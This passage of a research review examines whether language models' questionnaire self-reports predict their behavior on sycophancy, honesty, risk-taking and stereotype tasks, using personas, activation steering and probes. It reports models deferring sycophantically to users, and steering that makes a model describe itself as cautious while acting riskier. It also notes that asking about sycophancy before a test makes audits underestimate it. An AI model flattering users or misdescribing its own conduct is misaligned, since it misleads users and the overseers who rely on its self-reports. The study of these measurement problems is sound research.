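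For sycophancy, the two policies were using independent judgment and deferring to the user when uncertain. In the persona version, 30 short descriptions replaced the 27 grid settings, which gave 60 cases per model instead of 54. The questionnaire came either before the task in the same conversation or in a separate conversation with the same settings or persona. No prompt told the model to act consistently with its answers.

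The table shows the correlation between self-report and behavior within each model, averaged over the 11 models. Self-report is the attitude score for the honesty task and the intention score for the other tasks. Behavior is how closely the model followed the policy named in the questionnaire.

| Task | Grid, one conversation | Grid, separate | Personas, one conversation | Personas, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
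| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | .41 | .09 |
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .53 | .38 |
| Card game | .22 | .12 | .13 | .10 |
| Stereotypes | −.59 | −.66 | −.64 | −.63 |

For sycophancy, the agreement between questionnaire and task disappears when they are in separate conversations, and personas barely restore it. Agreement rises from −.07 to .09 with personas, and treating the 11 models as a sample gives that increase an interval of −.05 to .35. For honesty, most of the agreement remains in separate conversations, but personas weaken it. The card game shows little agreement in any condition.

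Average correlations across the tasks differed greatly between models. Qwen3 235B's average fell from .72 in one conversation to −.14 in separate conversations. Only Llama 3.3 70B and Claude 4.5 Haiku kept a clearly positive correlation in separate conversations, at .66 and .65, and personas lowered these to .50 and .40. Personas did not give any of the other nine models a clearly positive correlation.

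The honesty average also hides a split. In separate conversations under the grid, three models had correlations of .86, .95 and .97, while seven were at .15 or below. Kocielnik and colleagues averaged the correlations after Fisher's transformation,

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which stretches values near 1. If the other eight models had all been at exactly zero, this method would still have given an average of .44, compared with an ordinary mean of .25. Personas reduced the three high correlations to between .64 and .79 and barely affected the rest. A regression that gives each model about equal influence found no change at all. So personas weakened honesty agreement in a few models that had a lot of it, and an average drop from .53 to .38 is a poor description of the typical model.

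### How a questionnaire changes the task that follows

When the questionnaire and the dilemmas are in one conversation, 13 statements about, for example, independent judgment and the model's ratings of them are already in the context when the model keeps or changes its answer. The self-report is therefore part of the prompt for the behavior it is supposed to predict.

Kocielnik and colleagues' average scores show how strong this effect is:

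| Questionnaire earlier in the conversation | Answers changed to match the user | Cards turned over |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judgment, or a loss-averse strategy | 0% | 8.1 |
| Deferring when uncertain, or a gain-seeking strategy | 43% | 18.9 |
| Big Five | 17% | 13.2 |
| None | 55% | 8.9 |

A model gives way to the user more than half the time without a questionnaire, but almost never when it has just answered questions about independent judgment. An auditor who measured sycophancy right after asking about it would therefore find far less of it than users would encounter. The Big Five inventory also reduced sycophancy, although none of its questions concern moral dilemmas or deferring to a user. The inventory barely changed scores on the word-pairing test, which were 0.91 without it and 0.86 after it.

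The questionnaire may have its effect because the questions suggest a way of behaving, or because the model acts in line with the answers it gave. Kocielnik and colleagues did not separate these two explanations. A researcher could do so by keeping the questions and replacing the model's ratings with higher or lower ones. If the model's behavior then followed the new ratings, the answers would matter and not just the wording of the questions.

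In the version of the experiment that uses a separate conversation, the task prompt doesn't mention a policy, so apart from chance the model behaves the same way whichever policy the questionnaire named. The behavioral score still measures closeness to that policy, so a model that changes 90% of its answers scores low for independent judgment and high for deferring. If that model rates independent judgment higher than deferring, its correlation over the 54 cases will be strongly negative, but the correlation would be strongly positive if the model gave the same ratings and changed only 10% of its answers.

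The sycophancy correlation in separate conversations therefore mostly reflects one comparison per model, namely whether the model gives higher ratings to the policy it usually follows. An average of −.07 can result from some models rating their usual policy higher and others rating it lower, so it doesn't mean that self-report and behavior are unrelated in each model. The negative stereotype correlations probably reflect the same kind of comparison, which would explain why they persist in separate conversations.

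This is still a reasonable test of whether a model can describe its usual conduct, but it provides little evidence about whether a change of temperature or persona shifts self-report and behavior together. The cases within one policy are more relevant to that question, and the correlation between changes in intention and changes in raw behavior comes closer to answering it. That correlation was .16 for stereotypes and, in one conversation, .46 for the card game and −.02 for sycophancy. For sycophancy, the settings that widened the gap in intentions did not widen the gap in behavior, so the correlation of .47 arises because models both endorsed the policy of independent judgment more and followed it more closely.

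### What personas add to the self-report

The 30 personas are single phrases from a large public collection, such as "A former Olympic discus thrower" and "A bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians." Kocielnik and colleagues drew 500 at random and then repeatedly picked the one whose wording was least like those already chosen. This method ensures that the descriptions share few words, but not that the personas differ in caution or honesty. For example, the descriptions of a television set designer and a hobby potter may have no words in common, even if both personas have the same attitude to card games.

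To improve the correlation, personas would have to make self-reports vary more, and the same persona would have to produce a similar self-report in another conversation. The team checked both conditions. The table gives the standard deviation of scores within a model and the correlation between scores from the two conversations.

| Self-report score | Spread, grid | Spread, personas | Stability, grid | Stability, personas |
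|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | 0.51 | 0.63 | .53 | .67 |
| Attitude | 0.49 | 0.61 | .62 | .76 |
| Openness | 0.21 | 0.36 | .01 | .61 |
| Extraversion | 0.15 | 0.19 | .02 | .33 |
| Agreeableness | 0.13 | 0.16 | .07 | .17 |
| Neuroticism | 0.17 | 0.18 | .10 | .14 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.14 | 0.17 | .03 | .06 |

Openness changed the most. Its variance, the square of the spread, rose from 0.044 to 0.130. If stability is the share of variance that repeats, the repeatable part grew from almost nothing to 0.61 × 0.130 = 0.079, while the remainder only rose from 0.043 to 0.051. The personas added repeatable differences between cases without making the answers much noisier. The spread of intention and attitude grew by about a quarter, but not consistently enough across the 11 models to be statistically significant.

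If behavior doesn't share this added variation, the correlation falls. Let $X$ be the self-report without personas and $P$ the amount that a persona adds to it, and suppose that $P$ is unrelated to $X$ and to the behavioral score $Y$. The covariance of $X + P$ with $Y$ is then the same as the covariance of $X$ with $Y$, but the self-report has a larger standard deviation. The new correlation is

$$r' = r\,\frac{\sigma_X}{\sigma_{X+P}}$$

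This is the one-sided influence from the six invented sets of cases, where a factor that raised only the self-rating lowered the correlation from .20 to .15. With the attitude scores, a correlation of .53 would become .53 × 0.49/0.61 = .43. The observed honesty correlation with personas was .38. The calculation shows that this dilution is large enough to matter, but not that it caused the fall, because the spreads are averages over all four tasks and the personas replaced the variation in settings instead of adding to it.

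One-sided influence also requires that the personas did not affect behavior, and the evidence for this is less complete. Kocielnik and colleagues report how consistent self-reports are under the same persona, but they report the corresponding figure for behavior only under the grid. In the card game, differences between models accounted for about 80% of the variation when models played as personas in separate conversations. Personas and chance together can account for only the remaining 20%, and separating their effects would require repeated runs of each persona.

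A few results suggest some effect on behavior. When the questionnaire and card game were in the same conversation, the correlation between openness and the number of cards turned over rose from .06 under the grid to .21 with personas, about as high as such correlations usually get in people. This increase was one of many comparisons and was significant in only some of the team's analyses. But openness was the Big Five trait that the personas changed most reliably, so an effect would be easiest to find there.

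De Duro and colleagues cite earlier work that shows a similar asymmetry outside personality research. Personas explained a sizeable share of the variance in a model's survey answers but had little effect on how it labeled other people's texts. Questionnaire answers may be unusually easy to influence because the questions are about the character that the prompt describes.

### Personas that do change behavior

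Other studies have found personas with strong behavioral effects. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) correlated each persona's agreeableness with the model's sycophancy in that role. The correlation was positive and significant in nine of 13 models, reaching .87 in Llama 3.1 8B and .85 in OLMo 3 7B, but it was −.48 in GPT-OSS 20B. Qwen 3 0.6B was sycophantic 100% of the time with every persona, so its correlation is undefined.

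This appears to contradict the finding that an agreeable persona barely affects sycophancy. The studies' designs could explain the discrepancy. A study with many personas at different levels of agreeableness can detect a difference between the least and most agreeable ones, even if the default assistant already behaves much like the most agreeable. The discrepancy could also come from differences in the models and sycophancy tests. Either way, the general claim that personas don't affect behavior is too strong.

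*Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) gave models personas with graded levels of risk-taking and estimated a risk parameter from the models' choices. It compared three kinds of persona. Some described attitudes and confidence about risk, following the Theory of Planned Behavior, others named the disposition directly ("You are a moderately risk-tolerant person"), and the rest used Big Five statements. The rank correlation between the assigned level and the risk parameter was .92 to .93 for the first two kinds and .88 for the Big Five statements.

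The Big Five personas, however, produced a narrower range of risk parameters (0.07 to 0.92) than the other personas (0.00 to 1.35). They also significantly changed two parameters that describe how the models learn, which the researchers had not intended. A validity correlation based on these personas could therefore reflect differences in learning as well as in risk-taking.

*Persona-Conditioned Risk Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) found even larger differences when GPT-4.1 gambled as a rich, middle-income or poor character. The poor character's sessions were 34 times as long as the rich one's. But the prompts also gave the characters goals. The rich character had $10,000 and was told to "Preserve wealth and avoid unnecessary risk," while the poor one was told to take calculated risks. The study argues that the behavior went beyond the prompts, since none specified how long to play.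 The size of the effect did go beyond them, but its direction roughly follows the instructions.

One of the graded risk personas includes the sentence "When a choice involves risk, you lean toward the safer option." A model that follows this sentence will describe itself as cautious and also choose safer options. Such explicit wording creates the same circularity between a questionnaire and a task that assigned trait levels create between two questionnaires. Agreement between the two measures is a useful minimum requirement for a questionnaire, but it doesn't show that either measure would detect caution the model hadn't been told to show.

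At the other extreme, a phrase like "A TV show set designer" contains no instruction about risk and may not affect the model's risk-taking. Personas between these extremes would be more informative. A researcher could describe a character's past decisions in areas far from the task, such as changing jobs or traveling without a plan, and test whether the model becomes less cautious in both the questionnaire and the card game.

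### Three explanations for a missing correlation

Self-report and behavior may disagree because the questionnaire is too general. Extraversion predicts little about what a person will do on a given afternoon, so it would be unreasonable to expect it to predict more about a model. The 2026 design tests this explanation by comparing Big Five traits with a more specific questionnaire. In one conversation under the grid, the best Big Five trait for each of the sycophancy, honesty and card tasks correlated with behavior at only .06 or .07, compared with .22 to .67 for the specific questionnaire. Only three of 88 Big Five correlations were significant, and only one of those was in the expected direction. Even with specific questions, the sycophancy result shows that self-report and behavior can disagree when they are measured in separate conversations.

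The comparison favors the specific questionnaire, as Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge. Its items name the policy, and much of its correlation comes from the difference between the two policies. The Big Five inventory names no policy, so it can only correlate with behavior through changes of setting. Its scores hardly repeated from one conversation to the next under the grid. With a stability of .01 for openness and .41 for the card game, the highest correlation one could expect between separate conversations is

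$$\sqrt{.01 \times .41} = .06$$

The near-zero Big Five correlations across separate conversations are weak evidence that broad traits fail to predict behavior in models. They mainly show that changing the temperature, seed and system prompt does not create differences in those traits. Without such differences, this design would have yielded almost no correlation even if openness completely determined risk-taking.

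The team argues that unreliable measurement can't explain the failure, because Cronbach's alpha for the Big Five scales was .79 to .86 with personas, as high as it is in people. But alpha measures agreement between items within a run, and the models answered all 44 items in a single response. If one answer influences the next, the items will agree even when the score would differ in another conversation. For conscientiousness, alpha with personas was .82 but stability was only .06, and stability limits a validity correlation between conversations.

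The task may also be a poor match for the trait. In the card game, points can be maximized by calculation. With one loss card among 32, a gain of 15 points per safe card and a penalty of 75, turning over $k$ cards gives an expected score of

$$\frac{32-k}{32}\times 15k \;-\; \frac{k}{32}\times 75 \;=\; \frac{k\,(405-15k)}{32}$$

which is highest at 13 or 14 cards. A model that works this out may turn over the same number as a racing driver or a retired judge, and then the task measures arithmetic more than risk-taking. The sycophancy task has a different ambiguity. Moral dilemmas often have no agreed answer, so a model that changes its mind may be reconsidering a close call, which isn't the same as flattering the user.

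Using four tasks was helpful because their different results show that findings from one kind of behavior don't transfer to another. But each trait had only one task, and the two honesty scores came from the same questions. If self-reported caution doesn't predict the number of cards, we can't tell whether the problem is the self-report or the card game. A second test of risk-taking, such as choices between lotteries, would help. If the two behavioral tests correlated across personas and the questionnaire correlated with neither, the questionnaire would be the more likely problem.

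Finally, the personas may be too thin to carry over from a questionnaire to a task. In the 2026 study, 30 brief descriptions did not restore the lost agreement, but they did not mention the traits in question, and it remains unclear whether richer characters would restore it. Han and colleagues' personas did name the trait and still had little effect on sycophancy or risk-taking, which is evidence against thinness as a full explanation. The graded personas suggest that thinness does matter, because choices follow the description closely when it is about risk and covers a wide range.

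Testing whether personas affect each measure would help separate these explanations. This requires giving every persona the questionnaire and the task several times, each in a separate conversation, and calculating how well each score repeats. Suppose that self-ratings repeat at .61 across personas and behavior at .05. The correlation between them can't be expected to exceed √(.61 × .05) = .17, so a value near zero would only confirm that the personas barely change behavior. If behavior also repeated at .61, the limit would be .61, and a value near zero would mean that the personas consistently behave differently but their self-ratings don't match those differences.

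## Activation steering as the source of variation

A researcher can use activation steering to make the same change to a model's activations during the questionnaire and the task, without persona text. If self-report and behavior still disagree, the reason can't be that a persona affected one conversation but not the other.

### Directions and doses

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a list of several thousand numbers for every token, which is a word or part of a word. The usual way to find a steering direction is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts and record these activations at a fixed place, often the last token. One set might describe people who love risk and the other people who avoid it. The direction at a given layer is the difference between the two averages:

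$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{risky}} - \bar{h}_{\text{cautious}}$$

Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out. Anything that consistently differs between them stays in $v$, whether or not it concerns risk.

The researcher then divides $v$ by its length to get $\hat{v}$, and adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\sigma\,\hat{v}$$

The number $\alpha$ is the dose, and a negative dose pushes toward caution. In their study of risk-taking, Kocielnik and colleagues set $\sigma$ to the standard deviation of the model's ordinary activations along the direction, so a dose of 1 shifts the activations at a layer by one standard deviation. Other studies scale the dose differently, so a dose of 5 in one study may be weaker than a dose of 0.5 in another.

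Steering may push activations by different raw amounts in the questionnaire and the task, although the direction and standardized dose are the same. Kocielnik and colleagues estimated $\sigma$ separately for each questionnaire and task because activations vary by different amounts in each. Steering also requires access to a model's internals, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial systems.

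### Nine ways to build a risk direction

Kocielnik and colleagues steered four open-weight models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured behavior with the card task and a balloon task, in which each pump adds money but may burst the balloon and forfeit the money. For self-report they used DOSPERT, which asks about risk, and a 44-item Big Five inventory, which never mentions it. They combined the Big Five scores into the profile typical of human risk-takers, which is high in extraversion and openness and low in the other three traits.

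The steering directions came from nine methods, which fall into four groups. Two used instructions about the task, such as "Take maximum risks." Two used the model's own choices, contrasting card layouts where it tended to turn over many cards with layouts where it turned over few. Three used descriptions of people who take risks, for example by investing in speculative stocks. The last two used Big Five profiles, which contained phrases like "extremely outgoing" but did not mention risk.

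The team read the model's probability for each possible answer instead of sampling answers. In the card task, the score was the log-odds of turning over more than half of the 32 cards. The effect of a direction was the score at a dose of +1 minus the score at −1.

Almost any disturbance of a network changes its answers somewhat, so an effect above zero proves little. The team therefore steered each model along eight random directions as well. They expressed every effect in control units, where one unit is the standard deviation of the random effects on the same measure in the same model. A steering direction passed if its effect exceeded the random average by more than 3.5 control units in the intended direction. The table gives the median effects in these units.

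| Source of the direction | Effect on behavior | Effect on self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | 6.2 | 6.9 on the Big Five, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| The model's own choices | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-takers | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Together, the descriptions and profiles provide 40 combinations of method, model and task, and behavior passed in none of them. Self-report passed in 31 of the 40 combinations with a questionnaire. With directions from the model's own choices, behavior passed in all 16 combinations, but self-report hardly changed. Only task instructions changed both, with behavior passing in 11 of 16 combinations and self-report in 24 of 32.

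Some of these results are close to true by construction, since a direction built from card choices should change card choices, and one built from Big Five phrases should change a Big Five score. The effects on other measures are more informative. Big Five profiles changed DOSPERT scores as much as Big Five inventory scores, so the two questionnaires share something that steering can change. Directions built from choices in one game had only 7% as much effect in the other game, so even the strongest behavioral directions don't seem to represent a general taste for risk. Kocielnik and colleagues note that in people, too, questionnaires about risk agree with one another, while behavioral tasks agree only weakly with questionnaires or with each other.

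*Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that directions based on a model's own behavior worked better than ordinary contrasts, but this advantage held across risky choices, judgments of how risky something is, and writing about risky events. How narrow a behavioral direction is may therefore depend on how researchers elicit the behavior.

The descriptions had little effect on behavior even at higher steering doses, averaging between 0 and 1.3 control units at doses up to 8. The team also gave models the same texts as ordinary prompts, which typically shifted scores about 11 times as much as steering at a dose of 1. Even with prompts, behavior accounted for only about 15% of the combined shift from descriptions and profiles.

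The team recorded activations for the task instructions and own choices at the point where the model commits to a number, but recorded most of the descriptions over neutral text. This difference could have given the first two groups an advantage on behavior. The prompts help address this objection because they involve no recording, and the methods still ranked in a similar order by their relative effect on behavior, with a rank correlation of .62.

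### Risk or large numbers

In both games, taking more risk means giving a larger number. An instruction to turn over as many cards as possible could therefore raise the score by making the model favor large numbers, without making it bolder. To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 more directions for surface features. One came from contrasting "Always choose a large number" with the same instruction for a small number. Others represented the rating format or agreement with questionnaire items.

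They then removed these features from each risk direction. If $q_1, \dots, q_k$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the surface features, the cleaned direction is

$$v' = v - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (v \cdot q_i)\,q_i$$

After cleaning, task instructions kept 32% of their effect on behavior (interval 18% to 47%), while the model's own choices kept 74%. The behavioral effect of task instructions no longer passed the control at any dose from 0.5 to 8, although their effect on self-report did. The contrast between turning over many cards and few, which doesn't mention risk, influenced the card task more than the risk command did (2.9 versus 1.9 in log-odds).

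The cleaning may remove part of the trait, since risk-taking in this game arguably means turning over many cards. But the own-choice directions show that steering can change the number of cards without relying much on this cue. Asking the model how many cards to leave face down would separate the two explanations better, because a direction for boldness should lower that number and a direction for large numbers should raise it.

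### Setting the sign of the correlation

The directions that move behavior and those that move self-report are nearly perpendicular, so a researcher can combine them almost freely. Let $\hat{B}$ be a direction that moves behavior and $\hat{S}$ one that moves self-report. Kocielnik and colleagues mixed them as

$$v_{\text{mix}} = (1-\beta)\,\hat{B} \pm \beta\,\hat{S}$$

and rescaled the result to length 1. With a plus sign, self-report and behavior moved the same way in 91% of cases. With a minus sign, they moved in opposite ways in 77% of cases, and in 69–89% depending on the model. A steered model could thus describe itself as more cautious while taking more risk. If a single internal direction controlled both measures, no mixture could have done this.

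These percentages exclude combinations in which the self-report direction, used alone, did not shift the questionnaire score. With those included, the figures are 87% and about 71%. The percentages are also based only on the sign of each shift, so a tiny change in behavior counts as much as a large one. Raising $\beta$ from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the rate of opposite movement from 66% to 87%, but reduced the effect on the card task from 42.4 to 8.8 control units.

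The choice of direction can therefore determine the sign of a validity correlation. Suppose that a mixed direction raises both self-rated and observed risk-taking by 1 point per unit of dose, that the doses have a variance of 1, and that each score has a noise variance of 0.25. The correlation is then 1/1.25 = +.80. Reversing the self-report part of the direction gives −.80 with the same model, questionnaire and task. Neither value measures how well the questionnaire works in general. In 48 comparisons without steering, the two measures disagreed 19 times, about as often as expected by chance.

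### Why a correlation over doses misleads

Even with an ordinary direction, the correlation says little about how much either score moves. Suppose that self-report rises by 2 points per unit of dose and behavior by only 0.1, again with a dose variance of 1, but with a noise variance of 0.01 in each score. The covariance is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2, the variance of self-report is 4 + 0.01, and the variance of behavior is 0.01 + 0.01. The correlation is

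$$r = \frac{0.2}{\sqrt{4.01 \times 0.02}} = .71$$

Steering has barely changed the behavior, yet the correlation is .71, which many researchers would take as good evidence that the questionnaire predicts behavior. Very different pairs of slopes can produce the same correlation.

| Change in self-report per unit of dose | Change in behavior per unit of dose | $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | .71 |
| 0.1 | 2 | .71 |
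| 0.155 | 0.155 | .71 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −.71 |
| 2 | 2 | .998 |

The correlation also depends on how widely the doses vary. If the researcher doubles every dose in the first row, the dose variance becomes 4 and the correlation rises to .89, although the model responds to each unit of dose as before. Removing noise also raises the correlation. Kocielnik and colleagues' scores are computed directly from the model's probabilities, so repeating a run gives an identical score. If the response is a straight line and nothing else varies, even a slope of 0.001 gives a correlation of 1.

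Even a random direction will usually shift both scores slightly. In noise-free data, those shifts would correlate across doses at close to +1 if the scores move the same way and close to −1 if they move opposite ways. A high correlation across doses is therefore not evidence that the steering direction is related to the trait.

It is more informative to report the two slopes separately and compare each with the slopes that random directions produce. If random slopes in the example had a standard deviation of 0.05 on both measures, the self-report slope would be 40 of these standard deviations, or control units, and the behavioral slope would be 2. By the 3.5-unit standard, steering moved self-report but did not clearly move behavior, which describes the data better than the correlation of .71. Kocielnik and colleagues compared effects this way and found that the ratio of behavioral to self-report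 effects, in control units, was about 25 for the model's own choices and at most 0.11 for descriptions and profiles.

Researchers need random controls for each model and dose. In the card task, the effects of the risk directions varied ten times as much in Qwen as in Ministral, but random directions also moved Qwen much more. Dividing by the control unit reduced the difference to about twofold. At a dose of 8, random directions disturbed the questionnaires five to nine times as much as at a dose of 1, so a standard set at the low dose would have been too lenient. On DOSPERT, however, dividing by the control unit made the models less comparable, so the median of 33.4 for task instructions is less certain than the other figures in the table.

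A single slope is also inadequate when the response to steering is nonlinear. In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Pinto (2026) steered models over a wide range of doses, both in ordinary chat and while they worked as agents with tools. In all five combinations of model and behavior in the main comparison, steering affected the model more as an agent than in chat at some doses and less at others. Responses on a questionnaire and in a card game could differ in the same way, so plotting both over the whole range is safer than comparing them at one dose.

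Measuring a model's activations does not replace measuring its behavior. In *ContextEcho* (2026), higher steering doses moved Qwen 3 32B's activations smoothly back toward those of a trained assistant, but a judge's scores for its visible behavior tended to fall, with a correlation of −.80.

### When the dose is too high

Increasing the steering strength eventually damages the model's output. Bas and Novak (2025), in *What Can We Actually Steer?*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, deception, double spacing and imitating Marie Curie. A judge model scored how strongly each reply showed the behavior. For most behaviors, the score rose at low strengths, peaked and then fell, while coherence and relevance dropped steadily. Average coherence was 49 out of 100 with steering and about 88 with prompts.

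Such damage can distort a validity correlation in either direction. A broken model may give every item the same rating, which lowers the correlation by removing variation. It may also answer everything with large numbers, which would raise the correlation by increasing self-rated risk-taking and the number of cards together. Pinto found an example of misleading damage in one model, whose response as an agent rose to nearly its maximum at a dose of 30, then fell to about zero at 43 as its output collapsed. A fitted curve suggested that the agent needed a dose about 20 units higher than in chat to reach half the full effect, but locating the halfway point directly gave a dose 3.6 units lower. Pinto excluded the case.

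Where researchers add the steering direction can matter as much as how strongly they add it. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) steered the same Llama model toward emotions such as anger and joy, using directions from classifiers they trained on different texts. The following table shows the share of open-ended answers that expressed the intended emotion (writing) and how often the model chose that emotion from a list (self-report).

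| Where they added the direction | Writing | Self-report | Fluency (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers, high dose | 92.4% | 33.8% | 2.4 |
| Two middle layers | 74.5% | 98.6% | 4.3 |

Steering appears to affect writing more than self-report in the first row, and less in the second. The rows differ in both training texts and layers, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. Banayeeanzade and colleagues treated severe damage as a failure of the method and kept only methods with an average fluency of at least 4, which rules out the first row.

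A fluency score is less useful when the answer is a single number. Kocielnik and colleagues instead recorded how much probability the model gave to valid answers. At a dose of 1, the median was almost 100% for the questionnaires and 98% for the card task. For the balloon task, it was only 4% even without steering, because models rarely answered with a bare number. Results from the balloon task are therefore based on a small share of the model's output probability. Researchers can set a minimum probability for valid answers in advance and discard doses that fall below it before calculating correlations.

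### Some traits are easier to steer

Steering varies some traits more than others. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (Zai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) steered three models along eight psychological dimensions and measured the results with a questionnaire scored from 0 to 100. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score for extraverted feeling ranged over 52.6 points and the score for extraverted thinking over only 11.6. The order was reversed in Qwen3 8B, where extraverted feeling ranged over 19.9 points and extraverted thinking over 25.0.

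Such differences affect reliability and therefore the highest validity correlation one could expect. If steering spread scores evenly over each of the two Llama ranges, and chance error had a standard deviation of 5 points, reliability would be .90 for extraverted feeling and .31 for extraverted thinking. The questionnaire would seem much better at measuring the first trait, even if it were equally sensitive to both. In Campbell and Fiske's comparison of same-trait with different-trait correlations, a trait that is hard to steer will tend to show weak correlations of both kinds.

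Steering can also shift a trait further in one direction than the other. Llama's score for extraverted feeling started at 81.6, and steering lowered it by up to 42 points but raised it by only 11. If developers have already trained a model to score high on a trait, most of the cases that steering creates will score below the unsteered model.

Bas and Novak found that steering worked much better for some types of behavior than for others. Their judge gave steered personality traits an average score of 91, slightly above the 88 for prompts, but gave steered imitations of public figures 51, compared with 89 for prompts. They suggest that steering can amplify a tendency but can't supply knowledge about a person. However, when they varied the dose, personality traits reached lower peaks than personas such as pirates and athletes, so their results are inconsistent about which behaviors are easiest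 to steer. They also tested whether a larger difference between the two sets of examples predicted more successful steering. The correlation was only −.05 across the 50 behaviors, so researchers have to steer a model to find out how much variation they will get.

Steering sometimes moves a model away from the intended behavior. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that the ordinary mean difference did this at most layers on three of four tasks. It also cites earlier work in which this happened on 30–50% of individual inputs. If this effect causes a direction to raise self-rated caution but lower cautious behavior, the negative correlation comes from the faulty direction rather than from a dishonest self-report.

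The effect of steering can also depend on the prompt. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, built Big Five directions from the activations of Llama 3.3 70B as it played 406 fictional characters. Steering reliably changed which statements the model selected to describe itself, but had limited influence on open-ended writing, and a character description in the prompt could easily override it. Steering may therefore have little effect in a study that also uses personas.

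### Do steered states resemble natural differences?

A researcher who uses steering as evidence about ordinary models has to assume that a steered cautious model is like a naturally cautious one. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that, under practical assumptions, almost no steered state exactly matches a state that any prompt could produce. This is partly because there are only countably many prompts, so they can produce only countably many states in a continuous space, and adding a steering direction almost certainly produces a state that is not among them.

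This proof is limited evidence against steering, because a steered state could differ only slightly from a natural state and produce the same behavior. Mishra and colleagues also searched in three models for prompts that would reproduce the steered states, and even the closest states they found were far from the steered ones. That result is more relevant, though no search can cover every prompt.

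There is also evidence that intermediate doses can put the model in unnatural states. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that ordinary activations for related concepts, such as the days of the week, lie along a curve. Steering in a straight line made the model jump between non-adjacent days, while steering along the curve took it through the days in order and gave more natural outputs. If degrees of caution also lie along a curve, equal steps in dose may not produce equal steps in caution, and the middle doses may not produce a moderately cautious model.

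Kocielnik and colleagues' scaling offers some protection against unusual activations, because a dose of 1 stays within the usual variation along the chosen direction at any one layer. But they added the direction at several layers, and the additions accumulate as the model runs. A dose of 8 is far outside the usual range even at one layer. Even when activations are within the usual range along the chosen direction, they may still be unusual in combination with the rest of the model's activations.

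For a more direct test, the researcher would give one model several questionnaires and tasks under many ordinary prompts, record which scores vary together, and check whether the slopes under steering show a similar pattern. If prompts that lead the model to turn over fewer cards also lead it to pump balloons less, but steering changes only the number of cards, the steering has produced a difference unlike the one that occurs naturally.

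## Probes compared with self-report and behavior

Steering adds a direction to a model's activations, and a probe uses the same kind of direction to read them. If $h$ is the list of activations at some point in the text and $\hat{v}$ is a direction of length 1, the probe score is

$$s = h \cdot \hat{v}$$

What the score means depends on the examples from which researchers built the probe.

### How a probe gets its meaning

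Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, built probes for four concepts: wellbeing (from sad to happy), interest, focus and impulsivity. For each concept, they wrote two system prompts, one for each end of the scale. The sad prompt asks for "subdued, heavy, reflective wording" and tells the model that it is really sad and not acting. Under both prompts, the model answered the same 20 to 24 neutral questions, such as what photosynthesis is. They then took the difference between the average activations for the two ends, as with a steering direction. They also divided each number in this difference by its variance, so that a few highly variable activations wouldn't dominate, and chose the layer that best separated 40 new texts.

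A sadness probe built this way may partly detect slow, heavy sentences. Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, had a similar problem with empathy probes in three small models. The empathic prompts told the model to prioritize human wellbeing, and the others told it to prioritize efficiency at a task. On 12 new texts, the probe for Phi-3 correlated at .71 with human ratings of empathy, but all its scores were negative. Cadile concludes that the probe may measure a lack of focus on the task more than empathy. The negative scores are weak evidence for this, since zero has no special meaning on a probe's scale. The contrast between the prompts is better evidence, because a model that neglected its task without showing empathy might also score as empathic.

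For risk-taking, Kocielnik and colleagues found that directions derived from a model's own card choices had little in common with directions derived from descriptions of risk-takers. Probes built from these two sources could rank the same cases differently, even if both are labeled "risk-taking".

### When the cases repeat the training

Suppose a researcher builds a caution probe from persona prompts and correlates its scores with self-ratings across a new set of personas. A new cautious persona produces activations similar to those produced by the cautious training prompt, so the probe score reflects the instruction, just as the self-rating does. The correlation is circular in the same way as one between two questionnaires answered under assigned trait levels.

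Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tested their probes in a similarly circular way. They built a tool that shows people a chatbot's likely personality before they talk to it. Claude Haiku wrote contrasting system prompts for eight traits, and the researchers built a probe for each trait from Llama 3.2 3B's answers under these prompts. Haiku then wrote 25 more system prompts per trait, each expressing the trait at one of five levels. The level explained 73–90% of the variance in probe scores for five of the traits, including empathy and toxicity (correlations of .85–.95), but only 34% for hallucination (.58).

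Karny and colleagues call this predictive validity, but their test didn't include the chatbot's behavior. A probe could have passed by recognizing how Haiku words a request for empathy. They also chose the layer where the scores fitted these prompts best, which makes the fit look better than it would on new prompts. Shorter prompts gave larger scores even when the meaning was the same, which is a clear example of method variance.

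The circularity also affects Karny and colleagues' conclusion that people misjudge how their chatbots will behave. Eighty people designed a chatbot for emotional support and predicted its traits, and their predictions differed significantly from the probe scores for 11 of 15 traits. If the probe scores didn't match the chatbots' actual behavior, some of those predictions may have been accurate.

Some researchers filter the training answers to ensure the prompts had an effect. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) built directions for 240 traits and kept a trait only if a judge saw large differences between answers under opposing prompts. Filtering helps tie the direction to the text the model writes, but the differences still come from instructions. To avoid testing the direction on the same kind of variation used in training, a researcher can take test cases from another source, such as ordinary conversations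 without a persona.

### When the cases are steered along the probe

Steering along the probe's own direction causes a more exact kind of circularity. If $h' = h + \alpha\hat{v}$, the new score is

$$s' = (h + \alpha\hat{v}) \cdot \hat{v} = s + \alpha$$

because a direction of length 1 multiplied by itself gives 1. For example, take a model with only two activations, $h = (3, 1)$, and the direction $\hat{v} = (0.6, 0.8)$.

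| Dose | Activations | Probe score | Invented self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | (0, −3) | −2.4 | 4.0 |
| 0 | (3, 1) | 2.6 | 4.1 |
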